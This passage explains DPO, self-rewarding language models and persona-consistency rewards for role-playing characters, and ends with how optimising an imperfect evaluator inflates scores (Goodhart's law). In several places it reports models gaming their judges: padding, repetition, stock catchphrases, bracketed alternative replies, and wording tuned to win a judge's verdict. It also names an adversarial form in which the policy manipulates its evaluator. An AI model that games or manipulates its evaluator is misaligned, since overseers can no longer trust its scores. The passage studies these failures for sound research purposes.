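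But the same equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Apart from the last term, the reward is a log-ratio that measures how much more probable a response is under the best policy than under the reference model.

The next step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to turn scores into predicted choices. It gives the probability that the chosen response $y_w$ beats the rejected response $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Now put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability gives the DPO loss for one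 pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \, (h_w - h_l)$$

Training lowers the loss by widening the margin $m$. The gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which starts at one half and shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the label. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further. In the formula for $\pi^*$, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two replies by $e^{2}$, or about 7, when $\beta$ is 0.5, and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, when $\beta$ is 0.1. Pan and colleagues say values between 0.03 and 0.1 are common, though the LLM-jp-4 developers used 0.5.

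### What happens to the cook

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical. Both log-ratios are 0, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose that after some updates the recital has a log-ratio of +2 and the freezer speech has one of −1. The policy is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the recital, and 0.37 times as likely to produce the freezer speech. With $\beta = 0.1$,

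$$m = 0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$$

The loss has fallen, so training is working as measured by the loss. It would have fallen by the same amount if the useful advice had been the chosen reply and had reached the same log-ratio. The formula includes the probabilities of the two replies and the label for which one won, but not whether the cook answered the question. DPO therefore reinforces the recital as it would any other chosen reply. The same weights produce the replies to every prompt, so the habit can spread to other questions.

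The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −4 would also give a margin of 0.3, even though the chosen reply would have become less likely than before.

A result from Pan and colleagues shows how far a tilt in the labels can move the policy. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

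$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose 10% of the cook's replies are recitals before training. The developer picks rejected replies at random, so 10% of those are recitals too, but the judge's error raises the share among chosen replies to 40%. If all recitals have one ratio and all other replies have another, the formula puts recitals at 40% of the trained policy's output with $\beta = 1$, at 80% with $\beta = 0.5$, and at almost 100% with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs stop before they reach this minimum, so the actual shift will be smaller, but recitals can still be much more common in the trained policy's output than among the chosen replies.

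The same sharpening can make good replies monotonous. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. DPO training reduced the variety further. They raised diversity by up to 45.6% over online DPO by choosing rare responses among the good ones and rejecting common ones. Raising $\beta$ also preserves variety, but it keeps the policy closer to the original model's faults too.

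### What the loss discards

The judge gave the recital 3.0 and the freezer speech 0.7. If the scores had been 2.1 and 2.0, the loss would have been the same, because DPO receives only the order.

The Bradley–Terry model accounts for the size of the gap between two scores. If the scores were rewards in that model, the higher-scoring reply would win 91% of comparisons at a gap of 2.3 and 52% at a gap of 0.1. Labels from many independent raters would show those proportions, but a developer who always marks the higher-scoring reply as chosen records a 100% win rate in both cases.

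As a result, a near tie that the judge got wrong counts as much at the start of training as a clear and correct preference, and it can count for more later. If the policy has learned from other pairs that useful advice is better, a pair in which such advice is wrongly labelled as rejected will have a negative margin. At a margin of −1, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.73, compared with 0.27 for a correctly labelled pair at +1. The pairs that most contradict what the policy has learned, including mislabelled ones, therefore get the largest weights.

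There is also no point at which a pair has been learned well enough. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training can push a trivial preference as far as an important one. A soft label fixes this. If $p$ is the probability that the chosen reply is really better, the loss becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest at $m = \log(p/(1-p))$. For the two gaps above, training would aim for margins of 2.3 and 0.1.

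*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested a version of DPO that uses the judge's confidence. Two ways of converting confidence into a reward beat standard DPO in 71% and 67% of debates, and using the confidence directly did slightly better than either. But a debater wins by convincing the judge, so these results show that the extra information helps to optimise the judge's verdict. It would also help a policy exploit a flawed judge, because a soft label preserves the judge's confidence even when it is misplaced.

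### Repeated rounds and models that judge themselves

A fixed set of pairs becomes less useful as training proceeds, because the policy stops generating replies like those in the pairs. Iterative DPO therefore repeats the loop with new samples from the updated policy, which brings it closer to online training and its risk of over-optimisation. The reference model is often the policy from the previous round, in which case $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not its total distance from the original model.

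The evaluator can be the policy itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a scale up to 5. They averaged the grades, paired the best response with the worst, and discarded pairs with equal scores. They ran two rounds of DPO, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second.

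The model also became a slightly better judge over the two rounds of self-training, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. The grading examples had already raised it from 65.1%. This suggested that a model could keep improving at both answering and judging without outside feedback. But its answers meanwhile more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the rise in win rate. In their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, Yuan and colleagues also favoured the later models. They found little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and they left open whether the model was exploiting its own grading.

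Later work found that the method runs short of useful pairs. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four rounds of training with Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the last, but scores on two other benchmarks fell in the final round. The gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses, as graded by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size as the policy's worst samples improved along with its best. When the two responses are nearly the same, the updates that raise the probability of one and lower that of the other almost cancel. The labels probably also get noisier, since the judge's errors stay the same size while the true differences shrink.

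Their remedy takes rejected responses from the original model when those score lower, and chosen responses from a further-trained version when those score higher. It reached 29.4% in two rounds with about the same amount of computation. Most of the improvement came from the change to the rejected responses. This need not conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the rejected response matters little, because they made an exception for nearly identical pairs. Both the original method and the new one improved when an outside judge with 13 billion parameters replaced self-grading. An outside judge with 6 billion parameters did about as well as self-grading. Self-grading therefore removes the need for a second model, but it has no evident advantage in quality over a good separate judge.

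Another response is to train the judging skill as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that if the policy improves but its judging does not, the feedback stops being informative and the policy starts to exploit it. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model also grades its own judgements, and the researchers train it on the better ones. This raised its agreement with GPT-4 by up to 12% compared with ordinary self-rewarding at the same round, though not necessarily its agreement with people.

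A simplified theory shows what self-reward amounts to when it brings in no outside information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the reward as the log-probability that the current policy gives to a response. Putting that into the formula for $\pi^*$, with the current policy as the reference model, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A reply with a 60% chance against a single alternative rises to 69% after one round and 83% after two, whether or not it is the better reply. A model that grades with a written rubric uses more knowledge than this, so the formula describes an extreme case, but it shows how a policy can become more consistent without becoming more correct.

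Something similar can happen to a character's personality. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained it with DPO on its own output for several rounds. No judge assessed quality; the newest model's replies were always chosen over the original model's. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the traits often grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme, and in some runs the sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. The one exception was a run with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, where the growth stopped after the second round. Restarting from the original weights and training on the latest pairs could therefore keep a verbal habit from building up in the cook over the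 rounds, though it would not correct a judge that rewards the habit every time.

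## Training characters to stay consistent with their personas

The ship's cook has only three constraints, but a detailed persona can have hundreds, most of them irrelevant to any particular question. If a user asks the cook about salt beef, he needn't mention his brother in Bristol, but he mustn't say that he is an only child. Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, built an evaluator around this distinction and trained characters on its scores. Their models are old now, but the study is still the clearest full example of the method because a small classifier, a large language model and people all scored the same characters.

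### Active and passive constraints

Peng and Shang split a persona into short statements with one fact each. If a statement is relevant to the user's question, it is active, and the reply has to reflect it. Otherwise it is passive, and the reply only has to avoid contradicting it.

Two classifiers turn this rule into a number. A relevance classifier estimates the probability $g_i$ that statement $i$ is relevant to the question. A natural language inference classifier gives the probabilities of entailment, $e_i$, and contradiction, $c_i$, with the statement as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. The chance that the reply satisfies statement $i$ is then

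$$g_i e_i + (1 - g_i)(1 - c_i)$$

and the active-passive-constraint (APC) score is the sum of this over all the statements. A long persona produces a high total almost automatically, because a bland reply satisfies every irrelevant statement. Peng and Shang therefore mostly report ΔAPC, which subtracts the score of a reply that is neutral towards everything in the persona:

$$\Delta\text{APC} = \sum_i \left[g_i e_i - (1 - g_i)\, c_i\right]$$

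Suppose a user asks the cook what the notice on the harbour wall says. The persona has two statements: he cannot read, and he has never married. Reply A is "Couldn't tell you, sir. I never learned my letters." Reply B is "The ferry's late, so my wife will have to wait." With made-up but plausible probabilities, the scores are:

| | Cannot read ($g = 0.9$) | Never married ($g = 0.1$) | APC | ΔAPC |
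|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | $e = 0.9$, $c = 0$, so 0.91 | $e = 0$, $c = 0$, so 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.81 |
| Reply B | $e = 0$, $c = 0.9$, so 0.01 | $e = 0$, $c = 0.9$, so 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

The ranking is right, but nearly all of reply B's penalty comes from the wife, who lowers the score by 0.81, while reading the notice lowers it by 0.09. The formula rewards reflecting a relevant statement and penalizes contradicting an irrelevant one, so contradicting a relevant statement scores hardly worse than leaving it out. A cook who dodged the question with "It's too dark to see" would score only 0.09 higher than one who simply read the notice aloud.

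### Training on the score

Peng and Shang used DeBERTa-V3, a small language-understanding model with about 300 million parameters, for both classifiers. They had GPT-4 write and label questions and replies about a character, then trained the small model to reproduce the labels, a process called distillation. The classifiers used for the reported scores were trained on about 8,400 relevance labels and 18,900 entailment labels about Beethoven, Newton and Socrates. On other characters, they matched GPT-4's labels about 92% of the time.

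Peng and Shang built separate classifiers for each character to choose the training pairs, distilled in the same way from that character's statements alone. This left very little data for characters with few statements. Alice, the smallest persona, supplied 64 relevance labels and 144 entailment labels.

The policy was Gemma-1.1-7B-it, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It could get the persona in three ways: from a prompt with every statement, from a prompt with only the five statements most relevant to the question (retrieval), or from earlier fine-tuning on conversations that GPT-4 had written from one statement at a time. The policy wrote two replies to a question at a temperature of 1.0, and the reply with the higher APC score became the chosen one. Peng and Shang made 100 pairs, kept those whose scores differed by more than 0.2, and ran DPO on them for ten epochs (passes through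 the data). With the probabilities above, this filter would discard the pair in which one cook dodges the question and the other reads the notice aloud, so the policy would not learn from it.

The main test used three invented characters, so that the model couldn't know them already: Alice, an introverted guitarist with 8 statements; Bob, a rigorous professor with 19; and Eve, a secretive spy with 30. Each answered ten interview questions. Human raters memorised the statements and graded each reply from 0 to 10 in steps of two. With retrieval, the averages before and after DPO were:

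| Character | ΔAPC, small classifier | ΔAPC, GPT-4 | Human grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 6.8 → 7.6 |
| Bob | 4.0 → 5.2 | 1.7 → 3.8 | 6.8 → 8.2 |
| Eve | 4.8 → 5.8 | 2.4 → 4.2 | 5.8 → 7.0 |

Scores also rose after training for the other two ways of supplying the persona, for every character and with every evaluator. Across all nine comparisons, the average human rating rose by 0.4 to 1.6 points. GPT-4's scores rose more than the small classifier's in seven of the nine. If the policy had been exploiting quirks specific to small classifiers, the reverse would have been more likely.

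Peng and Shang then moved to six famous figures with up to 599 statements each. Here they also trained Gemma with nothing but the character's name in the prompt, since the model already knew something about these people. The small classifier gave these ΔAPC scores before and after DPO:

| Character | Statements | Name only | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spartacus | 77 | 2.3 → 2.9 | 3.6 → 3.4 |
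| Hermione | 146 | 2.3 → 3.2 | 3.0 → 3.9 |
| Voldemort | 201 | 1.4 → 4.8 | 3.0 → 5.0 |
| Cleopatra | 374 | 2.4 → 2.0 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| Caesar | 498 | 3.5 → 3.1 | 5.4 → 6.4 |
| Martin Luther King | 599 | 9.6 → 18.1 | 16.3 → 19.9 |

The average score rose from 3.5 to 5.6 with the name only and from 5.7 to 6.9 with retrieval. But Cleopatra's score fell in both settings, Caesar's fell with the name only, and Spartacus's fell with retrieval. King alone accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain with the name only and about half with retrieval. The fine-tuned version improved for all six characters but still averaged only about 1.3.

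Peng and Shang did not have people rate these replies, because they judged that remembering hundreds of facts would be too hard for human raters. So it is unclear whether a reader would notice Voldemort's improvement or Cleopatra's decline. An appendix adds nine more invented characters, including a Tang dynasty poet and a pet cat who talks to ghosts. GPT-4 scored all of them higher after training, and so did the small classifier, apart from one tie. People did not rate these replies either.

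### How far the human ratings go

Peng and Shang argue that the human ratings confirm that their gains are not just overfitting. The automatic scores can't rule out overfitting. One set of classifiers chose the training pairs and a different set produced the reported scores, but both were trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgments through the same procedure, and the other automatic evaluator is GPT-4 itself. If GPT-4 tends to accept a vague reply as reflecting a fact, all of these evaluators may well do the same. Peng and Shang acknowledge that their evaluation may carry GPT-4's preferences.

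The human ratings are independent of GPT-4, and their improvement in all nine comparisons is hard to dismiss. But there are few ratings. All the human averages are multiples of 0.2, which is what one grade for each of ten replies would produce. If so, Alice's rise from 6.8 to 7.6 is the same as four of her ten replies moving up one grade. The paper gives no error bars for the averages, and the raters covered only the three smallest personas in the main experiments.

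The raters' grading scale also defines a good reply the same way the APC score does. Only a reply that mentions all the important information can get a 10, and one that leaves some out gets about a 6. The raters were not asked whether the reply sounded like something a person would say.

The APC score strongly rewards completeness. Subtracting ΔAPC from the full APC score gives the expected number of passive statements, which for Eve is 13.5 per question. The small classifier therefore treated about 16.5 of her 30 statements as relevant to an average question. Since even the best system had a ΔAPC of only 5.8, a reply could gain a lot by fitting in more facts. This is an odd goal for a secretive spy. Eve's persona says that she poses as a cybersecurity consultant to hide her identity, but if a stranger asked about her work and she gave the cover story, she would get no credit for the statement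 that she works for a spy agency.

Peng and Shang also report that the small classifier ranked their seven systems much as people did, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99 depending on the character. When GPT-4 gave one overall grade on the raters' scale, its correlations with people were 0.81 to 0.92, and those of a small model distilled from its grades were only 0.55 to 0.81. Checking each statement separately seems to work better than asking for a general impression. But these correlations compare whole systems, one of which was not given the persona. Choosing preference pairs requires telling apart two replies from the same system, which is harder, and the correlations don't measure it.

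A persona score also covers only what the written persona states. In one test, Spartacus recommended books on the programming language C++, which contradicted nothing in his persona. He stopped after Peng and Shang added a statement that he knew nothing about modern technology and trained a new model. They considered both versions reasonable, since some users may want an ancient character who can discuss modern things. The cook's 1840 limit likewise rules out modern knowledge.

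The ratings are good evidence that the training made small personas more faithful, at least as the scale defines faithfulness. For large personas, all the evidence comes from evaluators that share GPT-4's judgement.

### Consistency across a conversation

The APC experiments tested single replies. Over a longer conversation, a character can drift, for example by forgetting what it said earlier or by adopting the other speaker's personality. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in simulated chat partners, students with a preferred way of learning, and therapy patients. Researchers use such simulations to train and test tutors or counselling systems. Language models not trained for consistency often simulate patients poorly, because they seem to recover after a few kind words.

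Abdulhai and colleagues defined three metrics in which an LLM judge $J$ returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be the persona and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ the character's lines.

**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that fit the persona:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The automated judge evaluates each line without the surrounding conversation, so it can't detect that a character has just said the same thing three times.

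**Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, after the first, that conflict with nothing the character said earlier:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Here the judge doesn't see the persona. In longer conversations, two of the models became less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that once a character has departed from its persona, the lines that don't fit the persona agree with each other.

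**Q&A consistency** tests whether the character still holds the right beliefs. The judge writes $K = 5$ multiple-choice questions about the persona, and the character answers them after each line. If $a_k$ is the correct answer to question $k$ and $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the character's answer after line $t$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

The character still has the persona in its prompt when it answers, so it can look up a fact it has just contradicted in conversation.

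Thirty people rated 75 excerpts to validate the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the paper's text and tables report different results. In the text, the judge agreed with people 76.7% of the time on average (Fleiss' kappa 0.400), and people agreed with each other 69.2% of the time (0.063). In the tables, these figures are 80.0% (0.552) and 72.9% (0.303). The tables are the better guide because their averages roughly match their breakdown by task. For prompt-to-line consistency, they show that the judge agreed with people in 74.6% of cases in open conversation, 90.0% in education and 88.2% in mental health. The low kappa among people suggests that consistency is fairly subjective.

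Abdulhai and colleagues chose prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 39,000 lines of generated conversation per task, then continued with PPO. The share of lines that the judge accepted changed as follows:

| Task | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After PPO | Relative gain over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
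| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

In open conversation, almost all of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, before PPO. Many of the training conversations were by a Mistral model that had scored 0.955 on this task, so imitation was probably enough. PPO made a large difference in the other two tasks and also made the patient more stable over time. In 60-line conversations, the judge accepted 88% of the patient's lines, compared with 57% for the original model.

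All these gains were measured with the metric that PPO used as its reward. The appendix describes only one judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for both reward and scoring. The test conversations were new but drew on existing personas. Abdulhai and colleagues planned to compute all three metrics after training but report only prompt-to-line consistency. People also rated ten excerpts per task from the trained models. Abdulhai and colleagues say these ratings support the gains, but they give no figures for the ratings. The results therefore show that PPO raised the score it was trained on, but not how much of the improvement a person would notice.

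In the appendix's sample conversations, the education judge's verdicts did not always match its explanations, which is a reason for caution. For each line, the judge had to write a one-sentence explanation and then answer YES if the line contradicted the persona or NO if it didn't. In one conversation, the persona was a college student who likes to connect different subjects. All five explanations described the student's lines as suiting this style, but three ended in YES, so the conversation scored 0.4. In another conversation, about Napoleon, a student who was supposed to learn through practical case studies never proposed one. Three of the five explanations described a contradiction with the student's background, but none ended in YES, so the conversation scored a perfect 1.0. PPO learns only from the verdicts, so it could raise the score by finding wording that makes this judge answer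 NO more often.

### Stock phrases, padding and changes of mind

The easiest way to seem like a character is to use the words that everyone associates with him. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) had models rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voices of fictional characters. In one of these sentences, the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training to get stronger. For the video-game character Zhongli, the large model GLM-4.7 turned this into a declaration about the power of rock, the study of alchemy and a contract with the land of Liyue. These phrases come from his keyword list, and the rewrite no longer mentions the weekend.

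An LLM judge gave GLM-4.7 an average of 4.92 out of 5 for persona consistency, compared with 3.14 for Zhu's own small model. A style classifier also gave GLM-4.7 a high score, 0.958 out of 1. But GLM-4.7's outputs scored only 0.614 for similarity in meaning to the original sentences, while the small model's scored 0.878. When Zhu counted style only for outputs that kept the meaning, GLM-4.7's style score fell to 0.194.

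Human ratings were less clear. Raters gave GLM-4.7 the lowest marks for preserving meaning but the highest for naturalness (3.02 out of 5, against 2.83 for the small model), even though the naturalness question asked about forced catchphrases. They rated the small model slightly higher on overall usability (2.93 to 2.81). Perhaps fans enjoy hearing the familiar words. GLM-4.7 had not been trained against this judge, so the result shows only a weakness that training could exploit. To prevent that, a developer needs to score a reply's content separately from its style.

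Repetition is another way to score well. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, a social-work student called Anaís talks to a chef. She says that food can bridge cultural gaps and thanks him for his interest in her story, then does both again. The judge accepted every line and gave the conversation 1.0, because each line fits a young woman who loves cooking and cares about social justice.

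In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to produce the next line in everyday conversations without personas, and used the same model as the judge. The judge rewarded a line for matching the meaning of what the real person had said and for including all the same information, up to a total of 2. Before training, they found that the judge's scores on these criteria correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, which correlated above 0.5 with people's.

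The reward rose steadily during training, to about 1.4, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. Two raters then compared 100 of the model's lines with what people had really said, without knowing which was which. The original model won 36.5% of these comparisons, but after training against the judge it won none, with or without reasoning. Training also lowered the mean log-probability the model gave to the real lines, from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it.

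The trained models wrote long monologues, reassured the other speaker repeatedly and asked unnecessary questions. Some copied recent lines word for word, or put several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use for training. The reward for complete information probably encouraged the padding, since a longer reply is more likely to include what the real person said. The APC score's active constraints give a policy a similar incentive to mention more of the persona.

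A persona score can also penalize a character for changing in a believable way. Henry, one of Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated patients, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. He brushes the therapist off for four lines. When the therapist asks what he is afraid of finding out about himself, he admits that people might discover he isn't as "put together" as he pretends to be. A good therapist would probably consider this progress, but the judge marked the line as inconsistent because Henry's persona includes difficulty expressing emotion.

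Abdulhai and colleagues recognise that their method may penalise justified changes of this kind. They built it to stop patients from recovering too quickly, but a judge given one line at a time can't distinguish a sudden cure from a confession that the therapist drew out over several questions. The judge would need the whole conversation and a persona description that includes what might change Henry's mind.

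The trained patients show signs of a related problem. When GPT-4o-mini graded ten conversations per task, the patients scored 40% for adapting to the conversation and 35% for being informative, while the chat partners scored 72% on both. Abdulhai and colleagues don't report grades for the same models before training, so the patients may already have been rigid.

### Using human replies and expert preferences

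One way to avoid these failures is to train on what people really said. In the same experiments, Gandhi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model directly on the real lines. Its output then won 47.25% of comparisons against those lines, close to the 50% expected if raters couldn't tell the difference. A version trained to reason, with a reward for thoughts that made the real line more probable, won 49.75%. Both methods require real conversations, which a developer with an invented character doesn't have.

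Human replies can also provide preference pairs. *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used people's replies from persona dialogue datasets as the chosen replies, and answers its model generated without seeing the persona as the rejected ones. A natural language inference classifier measured consistency only in the final tests, so the policy could not learn to exploit the classifier's errors. But because people wrote only the chosen replies, the policy may also learn their mannerisms.

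Persona consistency can improve without any reward for it. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with a reward for correct answers only. Its consistency score on the role-playing benchmark PersonaGym fell from 3.19 to 3.06. When they put a randomly chosen persona in each prompt and kept the same reward, the score rose to 3.41. The improvement is modest, but the model had no persona judge to exploit during training.

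Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) combined automatic and expert preferences to train Eeyore, an 8-billion-parameter model that plays a person with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. They first fine-tuned it on 3,042 real conversations related to depression, each with a psychological profile of the speaker, and then ran DPO in two stages.

In the automatic stage, two samples from the same prompt were too similar to make useful pairs. By GPT-4o's scoring, the average reply already fitted 96% of the profile's attributes. So Liu and colleagues had the model write one reply from the correct profile and another from a profile with 30% of its attributes changed, such as a severe symptom made mild. They kept a pair if GPT-4o scored the first reply higher for fitting its own profile and the second was still reasonably probable under the correct profile. This left 1,933 of the 4,778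 pairs.

The expert stage was much smaller. Ten mental health professionals talked to the model and, at each turn, chose which of two replies was more like that of a real depressed person with the given profile. They expressed a clear preference in 82% of 317 judgements, so they could still see differences after the automatic stage. Liu and colleagues used 250 of these judgements for the final round of DPO. In both stages, they stopped training after one pass through the data because the model by then ranked every training pair correctly. Peng and Shang had made ten passes over far fewer pairs.

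Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students then compared Eeyore with two patient simulators based on GPT-4o. They rated Eeyore higher on all five questions, including whether it avoided sounding like an AI and whether it followed the profile, though not every difference was statistically significant. An automatic interviewer, which asked about each symptom directly and graded the answers from 1 to 5, barely distinguished the three systems. For symptom severity, Eeyore averaged 4.29 and the other two 4.28 and 4.22. Any model with the profile in its prompt can easily recite the right symptom when asked directly, while the experts also looked for polished phrasing and exaggerated sadness.

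Liu and colleagues did not test a version of Eeyore without the 250 expert preferences, so how much those preferences contributed is unknown. The automatic interviewer was too insensitive to show the effect, and more expert ratings would have cost too much. Most of the improvement may have come from the real conversations. Still, many projects can afford a few hundred expert choices, which can teach a policy about qualities that a persona checklist leaves out. For the cook, a few readers of sea stories could choose the more believable of two replies, and they would soon tire of replies that keep mentioning that he never learned to read.

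## Why optimising an imperfect score inflates it

Random error alone can make an evaluator overstate progress, even if it has no particular loophole, because picking the highest-scoring responses also tends to pick those whose scores are too high.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Write a response's score as its true quality plus an error:

$$S = Q + E$$

Suppose that across the policy's responses to one prompt, quality and error follow independent normal distributions with means of zero. Their variances are $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, so the variance of the score is $\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2$. (An error that raises every score equally has no effect on which response wins, so the model leaves it out.) The average quality of responses with score $s$ is

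$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

The fraction of a gain in score that reflects real quality is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance equals the variance of quality, $\sigma_Q^2$. The fraction is therefore $\sigma_Q^2$ divided by the variance of the score, and the rest of the gain is error.

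Now let both variances be 1, so that the score has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring of 16 responses therefore gains about 2.5 in score, of which half, 1.25, is quality. Other sample sizes give the same split:

| Samples | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with an error-free score |
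|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With this much noise, it takes 100 samples to get the quality that 16 would give with an error-free score. More noise also increases the gain in score while reducing the gain in quality. If the error variance rises to 4, the top-scoring sample of 16 gains 3.95 in score but only 0.79 in quality.

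The score is also a poor guide to quality among the top-scoring responses. In the equal-variance example, its correlation with quality is 0.71 over all responses but about 0.34 among those that score above 2.5. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that for normal distributions this correlation shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even though the average quality of the responses above it keeps improving. The paper calls this case benign. A developer who reports the gain in score is right that quality has improved but overstates by how much. Rescoring the selected responses won't correct the overstatement if the evaluator repeats its errors.

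### Why training goes further than selection

Selection can't take a policy far from where it started, because it only chooses among responses the policy sampled. Choosing the best of 16 makes any response at most 16 times as likely as before. If the ship's cook produces some odd speech once in 100,000 replies, that speech will appear in at most one in 6,250 selected replies.

Training also changes the policy that generates the next samples. If each of five updates made the policy exactly reproduce the previous policy's best-of-16 output, a response could become $16^5$, or about a million, times as likely. Online reinforcement learning makes far more than five updates. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while under best-of-$n$ selection it grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

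The evaluator therefore ends up scoring text unlike anything its developers tested it on. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, reports that many of these models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. The simple model above assumed that the distribution of errors stays the same throughout, but training changes it.

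### Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant categorised the ways optimisation can spoil a measure, and Gao and colleagues applied these categories to language models.

**Regressional Goodhart** is the selection effect already described. If a judge grades two equally good summaries 7 and 8, the one graded 8 becomes the chosen response, even though its extra point is noise.

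**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Suppose longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data because few of them rambled. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and a policy trained against it keeps lengthening its answers past the point where extra words help. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

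**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may score longer answers higher. Padding then raises the score without adding information. Length by itself never helps here, unlike in the extremal example, where it helped up to a point.

The classification also includes an adversarial form, in which the policy manipulates the evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

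### When quality lags and when it falls

With independent normal errors, quality lags behind the score but always rises with it. Correlation between error and quality changes the rate. If $c$ is their covariance, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the real share of the gain, at high scores, becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + c}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2 + 2c}$$

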